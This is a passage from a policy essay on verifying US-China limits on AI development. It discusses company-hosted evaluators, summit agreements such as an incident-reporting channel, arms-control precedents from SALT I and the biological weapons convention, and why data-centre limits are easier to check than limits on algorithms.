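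Evaluators inside companies are the nearest equivalent to the INF Treaty's sensor. They can examine secret models and publish their conclusions without revealing the models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have much the same access as employees. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI made agreements with four groups of assessors, under which it can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

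These arrangements help Americans judge American companies. They are much less useful to the Chinese government, which has no strong reason to trust evaluators whom its rivals admitted and whose reports those rivals can redact. No comparable group is known to work inside a Chinese laboratory. Evaluators would have to answer to both governments, or to neither, before their reports could support an international limit. That would bring back the security problem, because a visitor who can examine an internal model may also learn how to build it.

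The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that commitment.

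A channel for explaining incidents requires hardly any knowledge of the rival's strength. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into computers in the other, a prompt explanation could stop officials there from mistaking the accident for an attack, provided they believed it. The channel is worth having, but it cannot show whether either country is observing limits.

### Whether restraint can start without precise knowledge

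Rivals have reason to start anyway, because precise knowledge may never come. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that uncertainty about rivals is inherent in AI development, since research is secret, follows many lines, and surprises even experts. No government can therefore be confident of winning, which should make cooperation more attractive. The essay also describes certainty as dangerous, because a state that became sure it was losing might do something desperate. It recommends "structured transparency", meaning verification that confirms agreed facts and keeps the rest private.

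American analysts made several mistakes about Soviet missiles in the 1970s, but they could still count the silos that SALT I limited. A limit on very large data centres could work similarly, without agreement on how many months China is behind.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, suggests another way to begin, in which the leader shares some of its technology and the follower gives up the most dangerous research in return. Nuclear powers made a similar bargain when they offered help with civilian nuclear energy to countries that renounced the bomb. The follower stays close enough to the leader to resume racing if the sharing stops, so both have a reason to continue. In the paper's model, the bargain can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

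However, when the reward for winning is high, a deal is possible in the model only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. An American government that thought China was three years behind would see no reason to share anything, and one that thought China was level might be afraid to. An agreement can tolerate imperfect monitoring, but a large error about the starting gap could prevent the rivals from reaching one.

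The case against starting early is strongest for things that a cheat could do quickly and in private. In the same year as SALT I, governments signed a convention that banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly kept developing them for years. Making them required only laboratories that looked much like civilian ones, so satellites were of little use. Research on algorithms is more like making these weapons than building silos, and AI systems that do the research themselves would shorten the time between a decision to cheat and its results. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, *λ* would rise, raising the required level of detection.

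A limit on large data centres would be far easier to check than one on algorithms, but it would give companies more reason to work on algorithms that need fewer chips. As the companies succeeded, outsiders would learn less from counting data centres about what each country could build.
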